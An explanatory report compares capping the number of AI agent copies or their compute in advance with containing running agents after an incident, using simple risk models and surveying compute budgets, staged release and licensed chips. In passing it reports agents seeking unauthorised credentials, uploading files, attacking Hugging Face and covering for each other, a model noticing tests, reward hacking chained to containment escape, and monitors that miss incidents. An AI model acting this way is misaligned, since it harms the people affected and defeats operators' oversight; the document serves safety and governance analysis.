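# Limiting the number of AI copies in advance, or containing a running AI system after an incident

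## The two approaches and what is being compared

In an AI incident, a running AI system takes an action that its operator did not authorise and that causes harm or easily could. Operators can keep such incidents small in two broad ways. They can decide beforehand how many copies of a system may run or how much computing power those copies may use, or they can let the system run at whatever scale is useful and prepare to notice, stop and isolate it once it misbehaves. Most operators do some of both, but money and engineers' time spent on one cannot be spent on the other, so it matters which does more to keep incidents small.

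### From one model to thousands of copies

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. To use the model, a company loads the weights onto specialised chips and feeds in text. The chips then calculate a reply piece by piece, running through the weights again for each piece. The computing power this takes is called inference compute, as distinct from the training compute used to produce the weights.

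A copy is one running instance of a model, with its own task and its own memory of what it has done so far. Running a model does not use up its weights, so the same weights can support one copy or a hundred thousand, and starting another takes only an instruction and some free capacity on the chips. One set of chips often serves many copies at once, so each copy is not necessarily a separate machine. The industry calls a copy an agent when it can act as well as answer, for example by running programs, browsing the web, or working through a long task without a person prompting every step.

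Since 16 October 2026, some ChatGPT Pro subscribers have been able to send one request to multiple AI agents, which work on it at the same time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026). Researchers do the same on a larger scale. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes an October 2026 project on data from millions of mouse brain cells. Thousands of agents running OpenAI's life-sciences model each took one genetic change, studied how the cells responded and searched the literature for an explanation. They finished in 32 minutes. The team estimated that people would need months to a year to do the same review one gene at a time.

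AI companies routinely run agents at this scale for their own work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on its own use in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. That is roughly a thousand decisions a day for each of the 30,000 agents.

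### Quantity limits and containment

A quantity limit is a ceiling, set in advance, on the number of copies of a model, the inference compute it uses, or the number of users and systems it reaches. The operator may enforce it through software quotas, contracts or control of the chips. A common example is a rate limit, which caps how many requests each customer of a company selling access to a model can make per minute. Abnormal AI, which uses agents to investigate suspicious emails, reports in *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* that it cannot get past the rate limits of the models it relies on by adding more of its own machines. Sellers impose these caps mostly to share out scarce chips, but the caps also limit what a customer's runaway program can do overnight.

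Containment is everything the operator does to stop an incident from growing once it has begun, such as pausing copies, shutting them down, cutting connections and revoking access. For example, a programmer contains an incident when they see a coding agent deleting files outside its project, press stop and cancel the agent's password.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also uses "containment" for the steps that arrest an incident under way, but it covers only cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" or impossible, which are far more serious than those a programmer can end with a stop button. It groups rate limiters and sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment) with kill switches as "circuit breakers", meaning automatic interventions that operators put in place beforehand and can quickly reset. A comparison of the two approaches must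 separate these measures. A rate limiter is a quantity limit if it is always on, because it then works even when nobody has noticed anything wrong, but it is containment if it tightens only after an alarm. A sandbox built before the system starts is isolation in advance, which is neither approach.

Some cases are hard to classify. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take before they carry it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. With a billion decisions, that is about 21,000 blocked actions in a month, or one every two minutes. This screening is containment with almost no delay if an attempted action counts as the start of an incident, but prevention if only a completed action counts. The first reading seems more useful because the screening, like other forms of containment and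 unlike a limit, depends on a monitor recognising the bad action.

### What a limit can count

A limit set in advance needs a unit of measurement. There are at least four options: copies running at one time, total runs over a period, computing power, and reach. A system can stay well within one of these limits while far exceeding another.

A cap on simultaneous copies, the intuitive choice, reduces peak use but may hardly affect total use. OpenAI measured its own researchers' use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least 4 agents at once and over 10% at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agent time came to 5.7 eight-hour "workdays" per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. If OpenAI had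 capped each researcher at 4 copies, the heaviest users would have lost most of their agents at busy moments, but each researcher could still have used 96 hours of agent time a day, about twice the reported figure.

Counting total runs over a period solves that problem, provided everyone agrees what a run is. Abnormal AI counts completed investigations, about 77,800 a day. Over two months, its system also logged roughly 1.04 million duplicate attempts to start an investigation, each of which reused a finished result. Counting starts would therefore give a noticeably higher number for the same work. Long-lived agents are harder to count. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Such an agent would still count as one run after a year.

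Computing power rises with both the number of copies and the time they work, so it avoids both difficulties. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine agents worked in parallel for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute. They recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task set them, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. A ceiling of ten copies would have allowed the whole project, whereas a ceiling of $10,000 would have ended it a little past halfway. However, compute measures effort, which is only loosely related to harm. Money is a convenient stand-in for compute (the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October at list prices, and the 90th percentile $23,000), but a price cut then loosens the ceiling without anyone deciding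 to loosen it.

Reach covers the users a system serves, the permissions it holds and the other systems it can connect to. One copy with an administrator's password to a hospital network can do more damage than a thousand copies that can only read public web pages, and the other three units don't measure that difference. Reach can also grow while the number of copies stays the same. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026, and Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* lists behaviours that include models seeking credentials they had no authorisation for, uploading files to the public internet, and communicating between environments that were supposed to be separate. In a staged release, a developer limits reach by giving a model to a small group, then deliberately widens access step by step.

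### Why quantity differs from capability

These ceilings do not make each copy less capable. If a model can find a serious security hole in a bank's software, ten copies can still find it, though they may take longer than a thousand would. A quantity limit therefore offers little protection against harm that one copy can do quickly on its own. Limiting capability would mean withholding the model, releasing a weaker one, or training it so that it lacks the dangerous skill.

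Using more agents can partly make up for limited ability, though. In the brain-cell project, the researchers compared the thousands of agents with a single agent doing all the work. Tom's Guide reports that on the largest workload the single agent cited 11 scientific references and the many agents cited over 700, and that human experts who did not know which system wrote which report preferred the one from the many agents 75% of the time. The number of references is a crude measure of quality, and much of the gain probably comes from having read more papers. But tasks often require reading more, including harmful tasks. Limiting copies therefore reduces what the group can achieve, especially when the work splits into many independent parts.

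A fixed limit on the number of copies also becomes looser as models improve. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. Taken at face value, sixteen copies in October could finish about as many of these tasks as thirty-two in March. The comparison is rough because, according to iXBT, OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Anyone who limits the number of copies has to revise that number with each new model, or accept that the same number of copies will be able to do more work.

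### The stages of an incident

Gruetzemacher divides incident management into detection, verification, response and recovery, and splits response into containment and removing the threat. The scheme follows a 2012 guide to computer security incidents from NIST, the US standards institute. To compare limits with containment, it helps to add the start of the incident as a stage and to separate the decision to stop a system from the act of stopping it.

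| Stage | What happens | Quantity limit | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A copy takes a harmful or unauthorised action | Leaves fewer copies that could start an incident or join it | Has no effect yet |
| Detection | A monitor, an employee or a victim notices | Bounds the growth while nobody knows | Monitoring shortens the delay |
| Decision | A person or an automatic rule orders a stop | Bounds the growth while people deliberate | Thresholds agreed beforehand shorten the delay |
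| Stopping | Operators pause copies, cut connections and revoke access | Leaves fewer copies to find | Ends the growth |
| Eradication | Operators remove stolen passwords, altered files and leftover programs | Leaves fewer places to search | Removes the means of a second outbreak |
| Restart | The system returns to service | Sets the scale at which it returns | Monitoring continues, and operators can stop it again |

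The response time runs from the start of an incident until the system has stopped. A limit on the number of copies bounds how much can happen in each hour of that time, while containment tries to shorten it. The limit's main advantage is that it works without anyone noticing the incident, but only for as long as the misbehaving copies stay within it.

The decision stage gets less attention than detection and may deserve more. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An operator who spends six hours arguing about whether an alarm is serious has six fewer hours to contain the system. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the risk, so the early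 rows of the table matter more than the later ones.

Eradication is easy to skip, because by then the system has stopped and people want it running again. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the situation that existed before containment. For example, a stolen password still works after the restart. In the worst case he considers, which is hypothetical, a hostile system has hidden its weights across consumer devices, along with a program that restarts it once the restrictions are relaxed.

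### The question

For the same cost, which of the two reduces expected harm more, and which reduces the worst case more?

Both approaches apply to deployed systems. Deployment has to include use inside the company that built the model, not only products on sale, because the best documented incidents happened during internal work. One was the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in an evaluation. Anthropic's 30,000 agents were also all internal.

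Expected harm is the sum of each possible incident's harm multiplied by its probability. The worst case is the largest harm that remains credible. The two can favour different measures. Suppose a company has ten small incidents a year, each causing 1 unit of harm, and a 1% chance each year of a large one causing 1,000. Its expected harm is 10 + 10 = 20 units a year. If containment stops nine in ten small incidents and seven in ten large ones before they cause harm, expected harm falls to 1 + 3 = 4, but a large incident that it fails to stop still causes 1,000. If a limit instead halves the harm of every incident and prevents none, expected harm falls only to 10, but the worst case falls to 500. The limit would not reduce the worst case if a single copy could cause the large incident by itself.

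"The same cost" is the hardest part of the question to define. A limit mainly sacrifices the work that the missing copies would have done. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Respondents didn't actually have to give anything up, but their answers suggest that a tight limit would sacrifice a lot of work. Containment needs monitors and drills, produces false alarms that interrupt legitimate work, and takes human attention, which is already scarce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated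 review, and according to Mint about 50 of these reach a person.

There are other options besides these two approaches. An operator can isolate copies in advance, from each other and from outside systems, so that a fault in one does not spread even if there are many copies and the response is slow. A developer can also train models to misbehave less often, which lowers the chance of an incident at any scale. These measures compete with limits and containment for the same budget, so a finding that one of the two approaches works better than the other in some setting would not show that it is the best use of the money.

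## How the number of copies affects the chance and the size of an incident

### The chance of at least one incident

Suppose a company runs N copies of a model, and each copy starts an incident at an average rate of r per day, independently of the others. Over t days the company should expect N × r × t incidents. On any one day a copy gets by without an incident with probability 1 − r. The company has a clean record only if every copy manages this every day, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − r multiplied by itself N × t times. For small r that product is very close to e^(−Nrt), and the chance of at least one incident is therefore

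1 − e^(−Nrt).

If r is one in a million per day, a single copy would average about 2,700 years between incidents. This rate is illustrative, as are the fleet sizes, response times and miss rates used with it.

| Copies | Expected incidents in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 15,000 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 30,000 | 11 | over 99.99% |

A company that goes from 30,000 copies to 15,000 halves its expected number of incidents but hardly changes its chance of having at least one. To bring that chance down to 10%, it would have to switch off 99% of its copies. A limit can therefore reduce the number of incidents at a large operator, but it can't realistically prevent them all. A small operator that goes from 1,000 copies to 500 also halves its expected number of incidents, and its chance of having at least one falls from 31% to 17%.

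By the same arithmetic, a trial of 100 copies over 30 days has a 0.3% chance of showing an incident at this rate, which is why small trials look so reassuring. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated, for each of many prompts, the probability that a model's reply contains something harmful, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. A few prompts accounted for much of the risk, and the highest probability for any single prompt rose predictably as the number of prompts grew. When the paper used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The models it tested are now old, but the statistical point should still apply. A rate measured in a small trial will usually be too low, because the trial probably misses the few situations where an incident is most likely.

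Nobody has a good estimate of r for real agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records, but it counts a whole campaign as one record, and calculating a rate would also require the number of copies that ran without trouble. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If each of the roughly 21,000 actions that Anthropic's screening blocked in August counted, r would be about 0.02 per agent per day across its 30,000 agents, more than 20,000 times the illustrative rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also multiplies a failure probability by the number of queries, found that the comparison between models depends on the definition of failure. One model produced gibberish in 6% of its replies, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14%.

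The rate also depends on how many things have to go wrong. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) treats an incident as a chain of five events and multiplies their probabilities: an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to raise its score, gets out of its closed environment, obtains usable access, keeps that access long enough to act, and escapes detection. In the paper's simulation, weak controls led to an outside incident in 2.5% of runs, strong monitoring alone in 1.1%, and strong controls throughout in 0.3%. The inputs were assumed rather than measured, so only the comparison between settings means much. Cutting the rate eightfold reduces the expected number of incidents as much as cutting the number of copies eightfold, but after either cut, an incident is still likely if there are enough runs. At 0.3% per run, 1,000 independent runs have a 95% chance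 of producing at least one incident.

### When one flaw affects every copy

The formula assumes that copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. They have the same weights, and often the same instructions, tools and software updates, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once.

Suppose 30,000 copies each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. The average is then three failures a year, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do fail independently, about three will fail in a typical year, and more than ten almost never will. If they all have the same flaw and it makes them fail together, there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that all 30,000 fail, and otherwise none do.

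Cutting the fleet from 30,000 copies to 3,000 lowers the average number of failures from 3 to 0.3, whether the copies fail independently or share a flaw. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure drops from 95% to 26%. If they share a flaw, the chance stays at one in 10,000, but the limit reduces the harm because 3,000 copies fail instead of 30,000.

Real copies seem to fall between these extremes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause. Agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs and rarely caused harm in the control. These rates apply to copies that have already met the hazard, so they are far higher than any plausible daily rate. If ten copies meet the same hazard and err independently at these rates, the chance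 that at least one makes the mistake is between 86% and 98%. A moderate limit therefore seems to have little effect on this chance, and the operator would have to go down to one or two copies to lower it substantially.

Sharing also makes repairs easy, because an operator can add a warning to every copy's instructions at once. In the same replications, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five models.

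Copies that share a flaw can belong to different companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, across health care, finance and education. A limit set by one company covers only that company's copies. Having agents check each other's work may not help, because agents on the same model can all fail on the same input, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

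An obvious remedy is to mix models from different developers. It does help with outages: *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's side, reports that most application developers keep a backup with another provider ready to take over. The evidence on mistakes is less encouraging:

- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.
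- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 programs to one specification, and many of the faults coincided.
- In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak models from the same company.

The strength of this effect is unsettled. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that measured similarity between models can almost vanish when the analyst picks a different baseline. For example, many models would get a hard question wrong even if they had nothing in common. It seems reasonable to assume that copies of one model share most of their flaws, but relying on a second supplier to avoid those flaws seems risky.

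### Copies multiplied by time

Once an incident has begun, its size depends on how many copies take part and how long they continue. The simplest model is

harm = copies involved × harm per copy-hour × response time.

If 10,000 copies each do one unit of harm an hour and the operator needs 12 days (288 hours) to stop them, the total harm is 2.88 million units. Limiting the number of copies to 1,000 reduces the total to 288,000 units. Keeping all 10,000 copies but stopping them in 30 minutes reduces it to 5,000. In this example, faster containment reduces harm far more than the limit on copies does, by a factor of 576 rather than 10.

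Both response times are plausible. *AIR* (2026), which describes an automatic incident-response system for agents, cites response times of days to months for ordinary computer breaches. The system itself usually took about as long to contain and recover from an incident as the agent took to do its own work. These times aren't directly comparable, because AIR timed individual steps within an agent's task rather than whole breaches, but the system's speed makes half an hour seem achievable for an incident that a monitor recognises.

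### Incidents that monitoring misses

The 576-fold figure requires the operator to catch every incident. Suppose instead that monitoring misses a share m, and that those incidents run for the full 12 days until something else ends them. Compared with the slow response, average harm is then

m + (1 − m)/576.

If monitoring misses a fraction m of incidents, a faster response can cut average harm by at most a factor of 1/m. For example, if monitoring misses one incident in five, even an instant response to the other four leaves a fifth of the harm.

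| Miss rate | Cut in average harm from a 30-minute response | Cut when the operator also runs a tenth of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 576-fold | 5,760-fold |
| 1% | 85-fold | 853-fold |
| 5% | 19-fold | 194-fold |
| 10% | 9.8-fold | 98-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 50-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 20-fold |

Limiting the number of copies to a tenth gives a tenfold cut in every row on its own, because it shrinks missed incidents as much as detected ones. It therefore does better than the 30-minute response once the miss rate exceeds about 10%. It also lowers the worst case. The faster response does not, because an incident that nobody notices still runs for 12 days at full size.

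Past a certain point, shutting down faster adds little. At a miss rate of 10%, cutting the shutdown time from 30 minutes to one minute improves the overall reduction from 9.8-fold to just under 10-fold, while halving the miss rate almost doubles the reduction. An operator considering a faster shutdown system should first find out the measured detection rate of its monitors.

The calculation assumes that missed incidents are as harmful as detected ones, which may not be true. If monitors mostly miss trivial incidents, containment does better than the table shows. If the missed incidents are the skilful ones and each does three times as much harm, limiting copies does better than the faster response once the miss rate exceeds just 3.5%.

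Larger incidents may also be easier to notice, which is an argument against limiting the number of copies. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of spotting each misbehaving copy, independently of the others. It will miss every copy 73% of the time when three misbehave, but only 0.5% of the time when fifty do. Misses are unlikely to be that independent when the monitor runs on the same model as the agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a model tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it is prone to make. If so, the monitor could miss the same action in all fifty copies.

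These comparisons concern a single incident, but a limit can also reduce the number of incidents in a year. If any copy can start an incident that draws in all the others, running a tenth as many copies leads to a tenth as many incidents, each involving a tenth as many copies, so expected yearly harm falls a hundredfold. If a shared flaw sets off the incident, or if each incident stays within one copy, expected yearly harm falls only tenfold, so tenfold is the more cautious estimate.

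### When harm is not proportional to copies

We have assumed so far that harm is proportional to n, the number of copies involved. More generally, harm could grow as n^a, where a is 1 in the proportional case. If a is 2, ten times as many copies do a hundred times as much harm. The value of a changes the effect of a limit on copies, but not the effect of a faster response.

| Exponent a | Cut in harm from a tenfold limit | Miss rate above which the limit beats a 30-minute response |
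|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 32% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | 3% |
| 2 | 100-fold | 0.8% |

Cooperation raises *a* above 1. Copies can divide up a task, share what they learn and cover for each other, as about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents did to some degree in the Hugging Face attack. Harm can also come from the interaction itself. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents in an electricity grid could follow one another and make prices unstable, although no single agent would cause this. The paper's scenarios contain no measurements for estimating *a*, but if harm came from pairs of copies, *a* would be close to 2, since 10 copies form 45 pairs and 100 copies form 4,950.

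Duplication pushes a below 1. Suppose the harm depends on finding one password, and each copy independently has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is 40% with ten copies, 99.4% with a hundred, and practically 100% with a thousand. Cutting a thousand copies to a hundred barely lowers the chance, whereas cutting a hundred to ten more than halves it. One copy that finds the password may be able to do all the damage by itself, in which case a limit helps only if it is low enough to make the search fail.

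The exponent is therefore unlikely to be the same at every scale or for every kind of harm. Copies searching for a way in might duplicate each other's work, then cooperate closely once they are inside. If a system starts more copies of itself, n grows during the response time, and a fixed exponent doesn't capture that growth.

### Populations that run on one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop a much fuller theory of shared failure in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve System, where both work. They start from the banking idea that losses on many unrelated loans average out, but losses from a shock that hits every borrower do not.

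In the basic model, each agent's harm has a random part of its own, which averages 0.15, and a shared shock with a 3% chance of occurring adds 1 unit of harm per agent. Average harm per agent is therefore 0.18. In a very large fleet, the agents' own random parts average out to 0.15. The shock occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so it adds 0.6 to the average harm per agent in those outcomes, bringing it to 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the average for the worst 5% falls towards 0.15 as the fleet grows.

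The 0.75 in the theorem is the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes, and it does not shrink as the number of agents grows. Total harm in those outcomes averages 22,500 units for 30,000 agents and 2,250 for 3,000. A limit on the number of agents lowers this total in proportion but does not change the 3% chance. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reducing dependence on any single model. A limit at each company doesn't achieve that, since ten companies with 3,000 copies each of the same model would still face one shock together.

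Failures can also pass from agent to agent. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out after a few agents, however large the fleet is. If the average is above one, the outbreak can reach a fixed share of the fleet, about 80% when the average is two. Dividing that fleet into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts at a single point to 5% of the agents, but an attacker who gets into every group can still reach 80%.

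A limit on copies helps against outbreaks that spread from agent to agent only if it also reduces how many others each agent can reach. It does this when every copy can reach every other, for example through a common message board. Cutting 1,000 such copies to 100 would lower the average number of copies that each affected copy spreads the problem to from 2 to 0.2. An outbreak that could have reached 800 copies would then typically stop after one or two.

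Network barriers may not be enough, because one agent can also persuade another through ordinary messages. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical routes alone, which is safe because it is below 1. Persuasion adds 0.4, and the outbreak can then reach 31% of the fleet. The two figures can be added only if an agent that has been talked into a harmful act can also pass on the technical compromise, which they assume.

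In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, giving every agent a different model doesn't fully solve the problem. If agents defer to each other more under stress, the harm they cause rises and falls together even without a common model. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. This suggests that agents without special instructions follow the crowd less than people do.

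The monograph is most relevant to the choice between limits and containment where harm cannot be undone, such as when an agent deletes a production database. Such harm happens at once, so under Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions, neither detection nor a faster response reduces it. Removing the agent's ability to cause the harm does, as does exposing fewer agents to the shared flaw. With their numbers, harm per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.304 if the flaw reaches the whole fleet and 0.039 if it reaches a tenth. They mention staged release of a model update as one way to keep that share small.

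This result follows almost directly from the assumption that review comes only after the action. Anthropic's screening comes before the action, so it can also stop irreversible actions, though it misses some.

When a deliberate attacker is involved, a limit on the number of copies can reduce the chance of shared failure, which changes the earlier conclusion that a limit has no effect on it. In one model, the gain from attacking a shared model grows with the number of agents that use it, while the gain from attacking a single easy target stays the same. Suppose the attacker gains 1 unit per agent from the shared model, the extra effort of attacking it cancels out 5,000 units of that gain, and the easy target yields 10 units. The shared model becomes the better target above 5,010 agents, so a limit of 3,000 would remove the reason to attack it. Better detection can backfire because the attacker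 shifts effort towards methods that monitors can't see, so more spending on monitoring raises the miss rate.

All of this depends on the chance of a shared failure, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and point out that an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none. Past attacks are also a poor guide, because most attackers choose easy targets and few recorded attacks were aimed at the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that supervisors test systems against assumed scenarios instead of estimating probabilities from past incidents.

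## How a limit on copies or computing power is set, and how it weakens

To limit copies or computing power, someone has to pick a unit, measure it, and notice when a system exceeds the limit. The calculations so far leave out these steps and assume an operator can choose the number of copies. A company can cap its engineers' daily spending with ordinary software, but a treaty that caps the world's data centres needs inspectors and satellites.

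| Limit | Who enforces it | What they measure | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on agents or rate of use | The employer, or the company selling access | Copies running, requests, tokens or money | The software refuses the next request |
| Compute budget for internal work | The developer, with an outside auditor | Hours of chip time, by purpose | Hours missing from the logs or filed under the wrong purpose |
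| Staged release | The developer | Who has access, and to which functions | An unknown user gets in, or a blocked function works |
| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licences | Computation since the last renewal | The chip stops, or an inspector finds one with a broken lock |
| National ceiling | A government agency | Computation used to train and run models | False reports, failed inspections, whistleblowers |
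| International ceiling | National agencies and an international body | The same, plus the location of chips | Undeclared data centres, satellite images |

### Caps on agents and on rates of use

Employers mostly cap AI use to save money. Apple is limiting each engineer to $200 a day of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. The media agency PMG limits its staff to $50. In the Anthropic safety project mentioned earlier, each agent cost about $22 an hour, so $200 would run one agent for about nine hours, or nine agents for about an hour. The median OpenAI researcher used twelve times Apple's daily limit in October.

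Like rate limits, these caps restrict what a runaway agent can do overnight. At PMG, employees who hit the cap more than once may receive a larger budget or advice on using a different model. Another agency, Roast, raises individual caps at busy times. This makes sense for controlling costs, but a cap that rises whenever people reach it gives less protection, because a runaway agent's bill may look much like a busy employee's.

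A cap on spending also doesn't restrict what the agent does with the money. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes capping the number of actions an agent takes in a row without a human. Osogami argues that if experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions are very low risk, sequences of T actions should be low risk too, so the permitted length can grow one action at a time. Counting actions is also easier than measuring computing power, because developers define in advance which actions an agent can take.

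A limit of 1,000 consecutive actions without human approval would be difficult to apply because it would cause so many interruptions. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents each make about 1,000 decisions a day, so they would need about 30,000 human approvals a day, while people now see about 50 transcripts a week. If the limit applied to each agent separately, a thousand agents could still take a million actions between approvals.

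### Compute budgets for internal work

A developer can also ration the computing power that its own staff and agents use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert usage on different types of chip into a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would then publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. The proposal is meant to slow AI development, not to limit the size of incidents, but any internal budget would need similar accounting.

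*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the proposal, suggests a disclosure every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects. Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will run research on chips outside the accounts or label capability research as something else, either of which can be done without an outright lie. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat.

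The budget restricts what copies do more than how many there are. In the proposal's worked example, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. If total computing power stays the same, about 2.7 times as many copies could work for customers. Monitoring for misuse grows by about the same factor, from 4% to 11%, so each customer's copy gets about as much monitoring as before. This would probably mean fewer agents inside the company, where the best documented incidents happened, and more outside it.

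*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests minimum shares instead, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all code and results from the safety share. Outsiders could then spot serious cheating without relying on an auditor to tell safety research from capability research.

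### Staged release

Staged release limits who can use a model, and sometimes which functions they can use. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, mainly ones that build or maintain widely used software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

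OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk and planned to give its full cyber functions only to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Getting past the access list requires an account or a stolen password, which the developer can look for. But a customer who talks the public version out of refusing already has legitimate access, so the developer has to recognise the breach from the conversation.

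Software companies release updates in stages to find faults while few people have the update. A small first stage will probably miss rare faults, but while it lasts, it still limits how many copies have them.

A developer can also delay some internal uses of a new model. Anthropic is testing a rule that bars a new frontier model from helping to improve the next generation for 14 days after its training ends, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait gives human researchers time to study the model before it works on its successor. During that time, the model may do security and safety research if Anthropic judges it safe for internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months. A breach would be hard to detect from outside, because permitted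 safety research and forbidden capability research could use the same model on the same chips.

For now developers set these stages themselves, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve Astra's security and test it further. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. Since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

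Governments can also restrict access to a model, but users may then switch to open-weight models, which nobody can restrict because anyone can download the weights. The US Commerce Department banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and later reversed the decision. According to Lawfare, the episode damaged trust among users around the world, and the defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models.

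### Chips that need a renewable licence

Software limits depend on the operator's honesty and competence, but a limit built into the chip would not, at least in principle. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes such a system in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Each chip contains a secret key for signing messages. A "governor", which could be a regulator or the chip's seller, permits a certain amount of computation. The chip counts down this allowance as it works and, once it runs out, stops until it receives a new licence.

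Such a licence works as a quantity limit while the governor keeps renewing it and as containment when the governor refuses. After a refusal, copies can run only until the current licence expires. Suppose 10,000 copies start misbehaving just after a renewal, and someone detects the problem in time to refuse the next one. With a one-day licence, the copies could run for 240,000 copy-hours before stopping. A ten-minute licence would reduce that to about 1,700, but a network fault lasting ten minutes would then stop legitimate work as well.

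Aguirre lists other controls that the same hardware could support. A chip could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. Several governments could share control by requiring, for example, three of five governors to sign each licence.

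The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed chips that could limit the total computation in a training run, under rules that several countries would set and update together. The chips were meant to resist tampering, even by a hostile state.

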